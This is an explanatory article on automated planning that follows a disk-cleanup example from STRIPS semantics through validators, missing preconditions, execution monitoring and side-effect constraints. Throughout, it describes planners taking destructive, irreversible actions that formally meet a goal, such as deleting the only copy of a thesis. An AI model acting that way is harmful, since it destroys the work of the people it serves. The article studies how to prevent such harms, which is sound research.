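# Explaining planning and search systems: why formally correct plans can be disastrous, and how to summarise a search for human inspection

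## What a planner does and what soundness guarantees

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out sequences of actions before anyone carries them out. A person describes the current situation, the available actions and the goal, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. Early planners steered a robot that pushed boxes, and researchers have since applied planning to tasks such as container loading and space operations.

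Many planners are sound, which means that every plan they return is mathematically guaranteed to reach the stated goal. The guarantee holds within the planner's action model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, a survey of ways to make AI systems understandable, Weld and Bansal (2018) explain why this guarantee may not be enough reason to trust a plan. Action models contain assumptions, and goal specifications are incomplete. If the unspoken assumptions are wrong, Weld and Bansal write, "a formally correct plan may still be disastrous".

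So somebody has to look at what the planner did, which raises another problem. Weld and Bansal ask, "how does one succinctly and abstractly summarize a complete search subtree?" A search tree is the record of the states a planner considered, branching at each choice of action. A subtree is the part below one choice, and it can contain millions of states.

### States, actions and a full disk

A planning problem consists of a set of possible facts, an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. The usual way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). STRIPS gives each action a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For the action of pushing an object from place m to place n, the precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. The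 delete list removes those two facts, and the add list adds the facts that they are both at n.

If a is an action whose precondition holds in state s, the next state is

γ(s, a) = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a).

Applying an action removes the facts on its delete list, adds those on its add list and keeps the rest. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) recount in *STRIPS* that the programmer of an earlier system by Cordell Green needed special axioms for everything an action left alone, such as the fact that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. STRIPS operators name only what changes, and the program assumes that all other facts remain true. This saves a great deal of search effort, but it is a sweeping assumption about the world, and nobody has to write it down for any particular action.

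The rule extends easily to numbers. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes this extension for PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning researchers adopted as a common notation. The numeric effects, such as lowering a quantity by a given amount, come after the delete and add lists.

In an invented example, a disk holds 100 units and has 95 in use. The files include a log (4 units), a cache (3 units) and the only copy of a thesis (8 units). The goal is to bring use below 90. Each of these three files has one action, which deletes it. The action's precondition is that the file is present, its delete list contains that fact, its add list is empty, and its numeric effect lowers use by the file's size. Each deletion counts as one action.

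The plan "delete the log, then the cache" is valid because both actions can be carried out in the model and the final state meets the goal. At the start, use is 95 and the log is present, so the first action is applicable. It removes the log and lowers use to 91, which does not yet meet the goal. The cache is still present, because the first action's description does not mention it, so the second action is applicable too and lowers use to 88. The one-action plan "delete the thesis" is also valid and ends with use at 87.

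### Forward search and the proof that it is sound

The simplest way to find such plans is to start at the initial state and try actions until the goal holds. *State-Space Planning*, a textbook chapter by Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso, sets out the procedure, forward search, in a few lines. The program keeps a current state s and a partial plan π. At first s is the initial state s₀ and π is empty. Then the program repeats these steps:

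1. If s meets the goal, return π.
2. List the actions whose preconditions hold in s. If there are none, return failure.
3. Choose an action a from the list.
4. Replace s by γ(s, a) and append a to π.

On the disk, the program might choose the log on the first pass and the cache on the second. On the third pass it finds 88 units in use and returns the plan.

We prove soundness by showing by induction that, at the start of every pass, s is the state that π leads to from s₀, written s = γ(s₀, π). On the first pass π is empty and s is s₀, so the claim is true. If it is true at the start of some pass and the program chooses a, the new state is γ(s, a) = γ(γ(s₀, π), a), which is the state reached from s₀ by carrying out π and then a. The program also appends a to π, so the claim is true at the start of the next pass. The program returns a plan only at step 1, when s meets the goal. Since s = γ(s₀,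 π), the plan leads from s₀ to a state that meets the goal, which is the definition of a valid plan.

This proof refers only to the model, so the same proof would hold if the model's author had put the log at 6 units instead of 4. The planner could then return the single action "delete the log" with a predicted disk use of 89, when the actual use would be 91.

A theorem that Vladimir Lifschitz published in the 1980s gives precise conditions under which the guarantee carries over to the disk itself, for actions without numbers. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) proved a version of it by machine in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*. The theorem treats an action as a function from states to states. The action must be possible whenever its precondition holds. It must make facts on the add list true and facts only on the delete list false, and leave the truth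 value of every other fact unchanged. If these conditions hold, the states computed in the model match the states the action really produces. For a real disk or robot, these conditions are empirical claims, and the last one covers everything the modeller did not think to mention.

### Completeness and optimality

A program that always returned failure would be sound, since it would never return an invalid plan. Completeness is the separate guarantee that a planner finds a plan whenever one exists. *State-Space Planning* has a proof that forward search can produce every valid plan through some series of choices at step 3, which is more than completeness requires. An actual program has to try the choices in some order, and it may run for ever, for example by repeatedly adding actions that drive a robot back and forth between two places. Abandoning any path that returns to an earlier state prevents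 this. The STRIPS search procedure was incomplete. It worked only on the preconditions of the action it had last added and did not backtrack over an action once its preconditions held, so it could not find a plan for exchanging the values of two variables.

A planner is optimal if the plan it returns has the lowest possible total cost. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Automated Planning and Acting*, compare the common search methods on this point:

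- Breadth-first search examines all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on. It returns a shortest plan.
- A* orders its search by the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. It returns a cheapest plan if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost.
- Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before it backs up. With a check for repeated states it finds a plan if there is one, though perhaps a long or expensive one.
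- Hill climbing takes the most promising action at each step and never backs up, so it can fail on a problem that has a solution.

All four are sound, because each of them tests the goal before it returns a plan.

In the disk example, requiring an optimal plan causes harm. Deleting the log and the cache involves no wasted step, since skipping either deletion would leave 91 or 92 units in use. But that plan takes two actions and deleting the thesis takes one, so breadth-first search and A* must delete the thesis. A depth-first search that happened to try the log first and then the cache would keep the thesis.

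### What plan validators check

A proof about forward search applies to the algorithm, but the program that implements it may contain mistakes. Researchers therefore use a plan validator, a separate program that checks whether a candidate plan solves a given problem. The validator does no searching, so for the disk plan it would only repeat the calculation from 95 to 91 to 88. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) explain in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* that the reason to trust a validator is that it should be simple enough for people to inspect more easily than the planner.

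The best-known validator is VAL, which Howey and colleagues first developed for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. They point out that a shared validator also checks every planner's plans against the same interpretation of the planning language. Without one, two planners can differ on whether a plan is valid, even if each has a correct soundness proof, because each proof depends on its authors' own formulation of what the language means.

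Validators have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL sometimes confused different facts. It could mistake a relation between objects named OA and OB for the same relation between O and AOB, because both pairs of names form the string OAOB when joined. They used this bug to construct examples in which VAL accepted an incorrect plan. The competition's own problems had never exposed it. In response, they defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a small trusted core checks every step of a proof, and proved that their validator accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan fits the definition. The definition takes 50 lines in Isabelle/HOL, against 224 lines of code in VAL, so a person has much less to read. The proof does not cover the program that reads the input files or the one that displays the result.

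Later work has widened the range of claims a machine can check. Abdulaziz and Koller consider plans whose actions take time and overlap, where a condition may have to hold throughout an action (a lift's doors must stay closed while it moves). *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) verifies a planner rather than just a finished plan. The planner works by translating the problem into a logical formula. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers the claim that no plan exists, which an ordinary validator cannot check because it needs a plan as input.

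All of these tools check a plan only against the model, so people still have to compare the model with the world. Given the plan that deletes the thesis, a fully verified validator would confirm that the file is present, subtract 8 from 95, find that 87 is below 90 and accept the plan. It cannot check a precondition that is missing from the model, because that precondition is also missing from its input. More careful modelling cannot prevent every such omission. Ghallab and colleagues call a planning domain "necessarily an imperfect approximation", because a modeller has to trade accuracy against speed of computation and against how well users can understand the result.

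### Why a plan is readable and a search is not

People can do this fairly well when the plan is short. Weld and Bansal imagine a planner that has produced a sequence of actions for a remote mobile robot. They suggest that a sequence of moderate length may be intelligible as it stands, and that a human could easily spot a problem in it. That seems right for the disk, since the owner of the thesis needs no explanation of what is wrong with "delete the thesis".

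The whole search tree behind the disk plan is small, with eight nodes counting the starting point, if each branch stops as soon as the goal holds. From 95 units, there are three possible first deletions. Deleting the thesis leaves 87, which meets the goal, so that branch stops. Deleting the log first leaves 91, and the next deletion can be the thesis (83) or the cache (88). Deleting the cache first leaves 92, and the next deletion can be the thesis (84) or the log (88).

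These trees grow very quickly. Let b be the branching factor, the number of actions available at each node, and d the depth, the number of actions in the longest plans considered. A full tree then has 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ nodes.

| Length of plan (d) | Nodes with 3 actions at each step | Nodes with 10 actions at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 111 |
| 4 | 121 | 11,111 |
| 6 | 1,093 | 1,111,111 |
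| 12 | 797,161 | 1,111,111,111,111 |

A plan of six actions fits on a few lines. If the planner can choose among ten actions at each step, the full search tree for that plan has about 1.1 million nodes, and a person reading one node per second would need almost thirteen days without a break to get through it. Doubling the plan to twelve actions makes the tree about a million times larger.

Planners try to avoid building the whole search tree. Fikes and Nilsson rejected plain breadth-first search because of the "undesirably large tree" it would generate, and had STRIPS look for actions relevant to the difference between the present state and the goal. Planners can also merge paths that lead to the same state. Deleting the log and then the cache leads to the same state as deleting them in the opposite order, so a planner that remembers the states it has already seen can drop one of the two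 paths and still find a shortest plan. On a disk with 30 files, there are 657,720 ways to delete four of them one after another. Merging reduces these to 27,405 different states, which is still far more than anyone will read.

People still have reasons to want the search tree. A plan does not record the alternatives the planner passed over, so it does not show why the planner deleted the thesis rather than the log and the cache (the foil, in the literature on explanation). Sometimes there is no plan at all. If the goal had been to bring disk use below 80, the problem would have had no solution, since deleting all three files leaves exactly 80. A search that did not merge paths would visit sixteen nodes and return failure. With 30 files and an unreachable goal, a search could visit more than a billion states before returning failure, even if it merged paths.

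## What action models leave out

Classical planning, the kind described so far, makes several assumptions about the world. Robertson (2012), in *Planning in Incomplete Domains*, gives the usual list: the planner knows the full state, every action has one predictable outcome, nothing changes except through the plan's own actions, and there are finitely many distinct states. Classical planners also treat each action as indivisible, so that nothing can happen halfway through it. It is easy to find cases on a disk where these assumptions fail:

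- The planner knows the initial state. Suppose someone measured disk use at 95 an hour ago, and it has since risen to 97. Deleting the log and the cache then leaves exactly 90 units in use, which is not below 90.
- Only the plan changes anything. If a download writes 5 units between the two deletions, use goes from 95 to 91, back up to 96 and then down to 93.
- Every action has one predictable outcome. A deletion on a network drive may work on one attempt and time out on the next.
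- Actions are indivisible. An action that compresses a 12-unit archive to 6 units seems to free 6 units. But the program writes the new copy before it deletes the old one, so use would have to reach 101 on the way, and the disk holds only 100.

Researchers have built planners that drop each of these assumptions, using probabilities, durations or incomplete observations, but somebody still has to write down what might happen. In partially observable planning, for example, the planner keeps a probability for each state the world might be in. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020), in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, point out that this requires a complete list of the facts that make up a state.

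### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They described actions in logic, where one cannot infer whether a fact still holds after an action unless a statement covers it. They noted that with n actions and m facts that can change, one might need mn statements about what stays the same. If a disk holds 30 files, and each file has one deletion action and one fact recording that it is present, there are 900 pairs of an action and a fact. Only 30 involve a change, so the modeller would need 870 statements that deleting one file leaves another in place.

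STRIPS does not require the modeller to state which facts an action leaves unchanged. If an action's listed effects don't mention a fact, the modeller may have known that the action does not affect it, or may never have thought about it. The planner computes the same next state in both cases.

The qualification problem concerns preconditions. *Execution Monitoring*, a survey by Fritz (2005), traces the problem to a 1977 paper by McCarthy and describes it as being unable to state, and reason with, all the conditions under which an action has its intended effects. McCarthy's best-known example, from 1980, is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can always add another condition to the list.

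The disk has a condition of this kind. On Unix-like systems, deleting a file removes its name, but the system frees the space only when no running program has the file open. Programs usually keep their logs open while they run. If that is true here, the first step of the valid plan "delete the log, then the cache" frees no space. The model predicts that disk use will fall from 95 to 91 to 88, but it actually stays at 95 and then falls to 92, so the goal is not met.

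Adding the obvious missing precondition, "no program has the log open", still doesn't guarantee that deleting the log will free space. The log may have a second name elsewhere on the disk, a backup system may have kept a snapshot that still holds the old data, or the disk may have switched to read-only mode after an error. Somebody also has to check each new precondition before planning starts, and that check can go wrong, for instance if the person running it lacks permission to see other users' programs.

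This is an argument from examples rather than a proof, and it does not apply everywhere. The rules of chess list every condition for moving a bishop, because they define what a legal move is. Actions on physical things have no such definition. For any finite list of conditions, one can describe a situation in which all of them hold and the action still fails. McCarthy proposed letting a reasoner assume that the only obstacles are those its information implies. The reasoner can then act on a short list of conditions, though an obstacle nobody mentioned can still stop the action.

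The ramification problem, which J. J. Finger described in a 1987 Stanford thesis, concerns the indirect effects of actions. When a robot moves, the parcel it carries moves too, and so does everything inside the parcel. A modeller who lists effects action by action has to work out all such consequences in advance. On the disk, deleting the cache frees 3 units, as described in the model, but the program that uses the cache may then build a new one that takes up the 3 units again.

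### Plans that work in most versions of the model

A modeller who cannot complete a model may still know where it is likely to be wrong. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the modeller record this by giving an action possible preconditions and effects as well as definite ones. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls, so the modeller marks "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball.

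Suppose the model contains K such marks. Each of them either holds in reality or does not, so there are 2^K complete models, called completions, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that one of them is correct. The modeller can give each mark a weight, the probability that it holds. The default is 1/2. If the unknowns are independent, the probability of a completion is the product of the weights of the marks that hold in it and of one minus the weight for each of the others. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

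R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over the completions Dᵢ in which π succeeds.

If we extend the definition to numbers, the disk example has two unknowns: whether the log is open and whether the program will rebuild the cache. Each can be true or false, so the plan that deletes the log and then the cache has four completions.

| Log | Cache | Disk use | Below 90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Stays deleted | 95, 91, 88 | Yes |
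| Closed | Rebuilt | 95, 91, 91 | No |
| Open | Stays deleted | 95, 95, 92 | No |
| Open | Rebuilt | 95, 95, 95 | No |

With even odds on both unknowns, the plan's robustness is 1/4. If the modeller thinks the log is open with probability 0.9, robustness drops to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The plan that deletes the thesis depends on neither unknown and succeeds in all four completions, so its robustness is 1. A planner that maximises robustness would therefore delete the thesis even if every deletion had zero action cost, because robustness measures how likely a plan is to reach the stated goal, which does not include keeping the thesis.

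Not knowing how an action works is different from the action having a random outcome. If picking up a heavy ball succeeded at random half the time, trying again would help, but if the gripper has a fault, every attempt fails. A robust plan therefore needs a second method that does not depend on the same unknown.

Nguyen and colleagues also assume that when an action fails, the state stays the same and the plan continues. In their example, the first of two actions achieves the goal but may need a condition that does not hold, and the second may achieve the goal by itself. A third unknown does not affect the result. The plan succeeds in six of the eight completions, a robustness of 0.75, but would succeed in only four if a failed action ended it. The open log violates the assumption that a failed action changes nothing, because the deletion frees no space but still removes the file's name,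 so the planner cannot try the same action again later.

Nguyen and colleagues find robust plans by translating the problem into conformant probabilistic planning. The task there is to find a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability, without observing anything during execution. Each unknown becomes a hidden fact that never changes. The planner starts from a probability distribution over 2^K states, one for each completion, and each action has a separate conditional effect for every combination of its own unknowns. They prove that a plan's probability of success in the translated problem equals its robustness in the original.

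They tested this with an existing planner, Probabilistic-FF. In one problem, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks. For each manufacturer, there was a 0.7 chance that none of its robots could lift the containers, so a plan using robots from k manufacturers had a success probability of 1 − 0.7^k. With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.3. For 0.4, it took about nine minutes and returned a 66-action plan. That plan used all five manufacturers, although two would have given 0.51, because the translation ignored action costs. In a satellite problem with five unknowns and a required robustness of 0.7, the planner found no plan within fifteen minutes, even though one with a robustness of 0.7075 existed.

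### Explaining failures during the search

DeFAULT, a planner that Christopher Weber and Daniel Bryce presented in 2011, accounts for the unknowns during the search. Robertson, a student of Bryce's, explains its design in his thesis using a modular printer whose manufacturer's documentation is incomplete. Feeding an A4 sheet through one component may cause a paper jam. A planner that assumes the jam always happens may conclude that no plan exists, while one that assumes it never happens will use the component freely. DeFAULT assumes that the component stays clear but records with that fact what would make it false.

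The planner carries these notes forward from action to action. An action fails if any of its preconditions fails, so its note combines theirs with "or". A fact that two actions could each have produced is missing only if both actions failed, so its note combines theirs with "and". By the end of the plan, the goal has a logical formula that describes every way of missing it. For the disk, the formula is "the log is open or the program rebuilds the cache". Robertson works through a three-action plan with five unknowns, which gives 32 completions. The plan fails if the first unknown turns out badly, if the second does, or if two specific others both do, which happens in 26 of the 32 completions.

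Counting completions exactly can be slow, so DeFAULT can instead count the smallest sets of unknowns that are enough to make the plan fail. The disk plan has two such sets, each containing one unknown. Plans with fewer and larger sets generally fail in fewer completions. The sets also give a person something to check, since "this plan fails if the log is open" is a more useful warning than a robustness of 0.25.

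Robertson compared several versions of DeFAULT with a planner that used the same search but ignored the unknowns. The five test domains included the printer, a model of chemical reactions in cells and a grid where the robot might get lost. Each run had a limit of twenty minutes. The results varied a good deal:

- On the printer problems, ignoring the unknowns was fast but gave the worst plans.
- On the navigation problems, the planner that ignored the unknowns matched the others only on the smallest grids, and only the version that counted completions exactly solved grids larger than 8 by 8.
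- On the chemical problems, all versions found plans of similar quality, so the extra reasoning mostly cost time.

Across the domains, planners that reasoned more strongly about the unknowns tended to produce plans that worked in more completions, but they also tended to be limited to smaller problems.

These methods handle only gaps that the modeller has marked. A modeller who does not know about open files marks nothing, so K is zero and there is only one completion. The plan that deletes the log and the cache then has a robustness of 1.

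### Finding facts that are missing altogether

Sharma and colleagues describe this as the difference between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In their example, a robot delivers objects from a 3D printer to a worker. A freshly printed object is hot, and the robot should apply a coolant before handing it over. But the robot's model doesn't include temperature, so a hot object and a cool one are the same state to the planner. The shortest plan is to deliver the object immediately, which may burn the worker.

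The proposed remedy, domain concretization, uses demonstrations by a person who knows the task. The person applies the coolant and then delivers the object. In the robot's model, applying the coolant is wasted effort. If the person always chooses the plan that works with the least effort, the extra action is evidence that the model lacks something. The method then searches for small changes to the model that would make the demonstration optimal, such as a new fact that "deliver" requires and "apply coolant" brings about. It adds as few facts and makes as few changes as possible, since infinitely many more complicated models would fit the same demonstrations. Several candidate models usually remain, so the planner looks for a plan that works in as many of them as possible, giving some more weight than others.

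The method makes the strong assumptions that the demonstrator acts optimally, the true model is deterministic, the robot knows all the available actions, and the missing facts are not part of the goal. It also detects nothing when the demonstration is valid in the robot's model and costs the same as the robot's own plan. Sharma and colleagues tested it by deleting up to three kinds of fact from complete models of two standard problems. A search that tried every possible change usually ran out of time when more than one kind was missing, whereas a search guided by the demonstrations examined far fewer models. They supplied enough demonstrations for the final plan to succeed in every test case, so they did not measure how well the method works when demonstrations are scarce.

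The last assumption matters in the disk example. Suppose an administrator demonstrates the task by deleting the log and the cache. Deleting the thesis is a better plan under the planner's model, so the method infers that the model is missing a fact. It could then add an unexplained precondition to "delete the thesis" that does not hold at the start. The planner would then spare the thesis because it treats the deletion as impossible, when the deletion was possible and the administrator did not want it.

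### Action models written by language models

Writing an action model by hand takes time and expertise, and researchers increasingly ask language models to do it from a description in English. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they fill in what a description leaves unsaid. It uses 103 planning domains whose actions people described in general terms, without listing preconditions or effects. It compares each generated model with the original by F1 score, which combines the share of generated items that are correct with the share of correct items that were generated. The best of 16 language models, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both preconditions and effects without a chance to correct its errors. Most mistakes came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects. A language model was also poor at finding such errors, agreeing with human annotators only slightly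 more often than expected by chance.

Automatic checks help mostly with syntax. On the same benchmark, *Agent2World* (2025) found that models written in one attempt had the highest textual similarity to the originals, 82.8%, but only 45.5% passed a validator. Letting a language model correct the errors a validator reports makes more files usable, but improves their content less. Similarly, *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) found that GPT models made few syntax errors but often got the meaning wrong, commonly in the effects of actions.

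An action model can be mostly right and still useless for planning. In *PSALM-V*, Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to write action models for household tasks in a simulator. The action models had F1 scores of 71% and 76%, but plans based on them completed none of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues then had their own system carry out plans, guess why they failed and revise the action model. This raised the F1 score to 91% and the success rate to 74%.

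*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes an action model, runs a planner on it and revises it, for up to 50 steps. A second language model reads the resulting plan alongside the original description and looks for violations of common sense. In one domain, a robot moves rings between pegs, and the description omits the rule that a ring with another on top of it cannot move. Language models often produced plans that broke this rule, and the second model could catch the error. The system produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for earlier methods of generating action models.

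*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports still higher figures for GPT-5.4 with a similar cycle of revisions, with 90% on one task from the PlanBench benchmark and 100% on three others. Another language model judged whether the plans were correct, and its verdicts on one task varied by ten percentage points between runs. PlanBench is also an easier test of omissions because, as Laule and colleagues note, its prompts already specify the preconditions and effects.

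Language models might also be used to repair faulty action models. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) gave language models faulty action models and test plans that should succeed or fail. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for a conventional repair program. But the action models it repaired passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain.

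The F1 scores and success rates above mostly measure agreement with a reference, usually an action model or a simulator that people built. A generated model can match the reference perfectly and still omit whatever those people did not think of. If the reference for the disk does not mention open files, a language model that correctly adds a precondition about them gets a lower F1 score.

### Noticing errors while the plan runs

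If the model cannot be complete, the system can still check the model's predictions as it carries out the plan, which Fritz calls execution monitoring. After each action, a monitor compares what it observes with what the model predicted. If they differ, it estimates the current state of the world and checks whether the rest of the plan will still succeed. If the plan will fail, the monitor requests a new one.

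One of the first monitors, PLANEX, ran on Shakey, the robot for which researchers wrote STRIPS. For every point in the plan, PLANEX had a list of the facts that had to be true for the remaining actions to reach the goal. Before each step, it looked for the latest point whose list was satisfied and continued from there, so it could skip actions that a lucky accident had made unnecessary and repeat actions that had failed. Fritz notes that it could also run for ever. If the model included an effect that an action did not have, PLANEX would carry out the action, find the effect missing and try again.

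In the disk example, a monitor would catch the open log immediately. The model predicts 91 after the first deletion, but the monitor measures 95. Deleting the cache would now leave 92, so the planner needs a new plan. The log's name is gone, and the only remaining actions are deleting the cache and deleting the thesis. Every valid plan now includes deleting the thesis, and the shortest is to delete only the thesis. The monitor has correctly detected an error, but the planner's response is far worse than leaving the disk at 95.

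A monitor observes the result of an action only after it has happened, which is soon enough if a later action can undo the damage. Fritz discusses universal plans, which specify in advance what to do in every state from which the goal can still be reached, but even a universal plan cannot recover the only copy of a file once it has been deleted. The trial-and-error learning in Zhu and colleagues also relies on returning the environment to its initial state after a failure, which a simulator allows as often as necessary. Their evaluation counts these resets against the method.

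Irreversible actions therefore need checks beforehand. Before deleting anything, the system could list the programs that have the log open, but only if someone knew to ask for that check. It could also move files to a recycle bin, which makes the deletion reversible but frees no space until someone empties the bin.

Monitoring can miss damage even after the plan has run. When the planner deletes the thesis, the model predicts that use will fall to 87. The monitor then measures 87 and reports success.

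## What goals leave out

The action model correctly predicts that the shortest valid plan for the disk, "delete the thesis", will lower use from 95 to 87 and that the thesis will be gone. But the goal specification requires only that disk use be below 90, so the planner treats any two states below 90 as equally good, even if the thesis exists in only one of them.

Losing the thesis is a side effect, a change that the plan causes but that isn't part of the goal. Losing the cache would also be a side effect, but nobody would mind. To avoid harm, a planner needs a way to identify which side effects matter.

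Daniel Weld worked on this problem long before his survey with Bansal. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a program that, when told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files without backing them up to tape. In their other example, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, even under orders.

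One solution would be a utility function, which scores how good each state is. It can express trade-offs, but the planner then has to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. Weld and Etzioni chose two simpler kinds of constraint, called dont-disturb and restore.

### Forbidding specific harms

The constraint dont-disturb(C) tells the planner never to make the condition C false. To protect files, C(f) could be "file f is on the disk or on tape". Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every file f and every step j,

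if C(f) is true in W₀, then C(f) is true in Wⱼ.

The thesis is on the disk at the start, so C(thesis) is true in W₀. After the deletion, it is neither on the disk nor on tape, so C(thesis) is false in W₁ and the plan violates the constraint.

Because the definition refers to the initial state, the planner does not have to repair old damage. If someone lost a file last week, C is already false for that file. The definition also means that dont-disturb constraints never contradict one another, since a plan with no actions satisfies all of them. For ordinary constraints, which require a condition to be true over some period, no program can always determine whether a set of them is consistent.

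The planner applies a violation test before it adds an action to a plan. It compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. If an effect makes P false and the constraint protects "P or Q", there is a violation exactly when Q is false. Deleting the thesis makes "the thesis is on the disk" false, so it violates the constraint if the thesis is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

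- **Disavow:** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. This doesn't apply here, because the thesis exists at the start.
- **Confront:** If the effect happens only under some condition, the planner makes that condition false first. For example, if a clean-up command erased documents only when a certain setting was on, the planner could switch the setting off. Deleting the thesis has no such condition.
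- **Evade:** The planner makes another part of the constraint true, so that the effect no longer breaks it. Here it would copy the thesis to tape before deleting it.
- **Refuse:** The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal, such as deleting the log and the cache.

Suppose there is a tape drive, and copying a file to tape takes one action. The constraint covers every file, including the log and the cache, so deleting those two safely takes four actions, while copying the thesis to tape and then deleting it takes two. The shortest acceptable plan still removes the thesis from the disk, but leaves a copy on tape. Without a tape drive, the constraint forbids all three deletions and there is no acceptable plan. Somebody would have to write a narrower constraint that protects only documents before the planner could delete the log and the cache.

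The constraint restore(C) is weaker. It allows C to be false during the plan as long as C is true again at the end. For example, a planner can uncompress a file, print it and compress it again. The formal condition is

if C(f) is true in W₀, then C(f) is true in the final state, or the goal implies that C(f) is false.

Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's goal and the user's goal above restore. The planner should therefore refuse a request if every way of achieving the goal breaks a dont-disturb constraint, but go ahead if every way fails to satisfy restore, for example by leaving one file uncompressed.

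The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a plan that achieves the user's goal and satisfies the dont-disturb constraints, ignoring the restore constraints. Then it turns each broken restore constraint into a clean-up goal and tries to extend the plan, dropping any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. This would be disastrous if the owner had protected the thesis with restore instead of dont-disturb. The planner could delete the thesis in the first phase, find no action that brings it back and abandon the requirement, even though it could have satisfied the requirement by deleting the log and the cache instead.

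Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that the first phase can choose an action whose mess nobody can clean up when another action would have made none. They had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, and explain that most actions in kitchens and software are reversible. They also admit several other limits:

- The method relies on the usual assumptions of classical planning, such as a fully known initial state.
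- Some tasks legitimately use up resources. A rule to use as little as possible might again require comparing every plan.
- The violation test itself is fast, but forbidding actions can make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or never stop.
- The constraints do not make the planner prevent harm that people do to themselves. Weld and Etzioni considered extending them to do so, but expected users to find this extremely annoying. A planner might also start tidying up while someone was still working.

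More recent research has looked for faster ways to enforce prohibitions. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. A planner could discard any state where the avoid condition is true, but it may still waste time exploring states from which it can't reach the goal without making the condition true. Their methods learn to recognise such states during the search. If the goal were to get disk use below 85, for example, every valid plan would include deleting the thesis, so a planner that had to keep the thesis could stop without trying the other deletions. In a large experiment, these methods often did better than only discarding states where the condition is true or translating the condition into a standard planning problem.

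### Minimising side effects in general

A prohibition works only if somebody thinks of the harm in advance. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues instead proposed methods that count side effects and look for plans with as few as possible. They distinguish three kinds of side effect.

In planning, a fact that can change is called a fluent, and a fluent side effect is a change to a fluent that the goal does not specify. Minimising these side effects doesn't save the thesis, because deleting the thesis removes one file while the safer plan removes two. Klassen and colleagues point out that counting side effects doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

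A goal side effect occurs when another agent, such as a person or a robot, could reach some goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards. The modeller lists pairs of a goal g and an agent i and gives each pair a weight w(g, i). The score of a plan π is

score(π) = Σ w(g, i), summed over the listed pairs in which i can no longer reach g after π.

The weights can represent importance, or the probability that agent i will act next, with goal g. In the disk example, suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the next agent will be the owner, wanting to submit the thesis, and a 0.1 chance that it will be an administrator, wanting to read the log.

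| Plan | Actions | Fluent side effects | Goals no longer reachable | Goal side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the thesis | 1 | 1 | Submitting the thesis | 0.9 |
| Delete the log, then the cache | 2 | 2 | Reading the log | 0.1 |
| Copy the thesis to tape, then delete it | 2 | 2 | None | 0 |

A policy side effect occurs when an agent's way of reaching a goal stops working, even if another way remains. If the owner opens the thesis from the same folder every morning, moving the thesis to tape causes a policy side effect but no goal side effect, because the owner can still retrieve it.

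In the main example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route cuts the animals off from all three places, so with weights of 1 the plan's goal side-effect score is 3. But the truck can clean up to three cells. A plan that cleans the right ones lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, which lowers the score to 1. This plan's policy side-effect score is 2, because the raccoon also has to change its planned route.

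To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into one that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve. For fluent side effects, a plan in the new problem works as follows:

1. The planner reaches the original goal with ordinary actions, which now cost nothing.
2. It takes a special "end" action, after which it can take no more ordinary actions.
3. For each fact outside the goal, it takes one of two bookkeeping actions. "Unchanged" is free but possible only if the fact has its initial value. "Changed" costs 1 and is possible only if the value is different.
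4. The plan is complete when it includes a bookkeeping action for every such fact.

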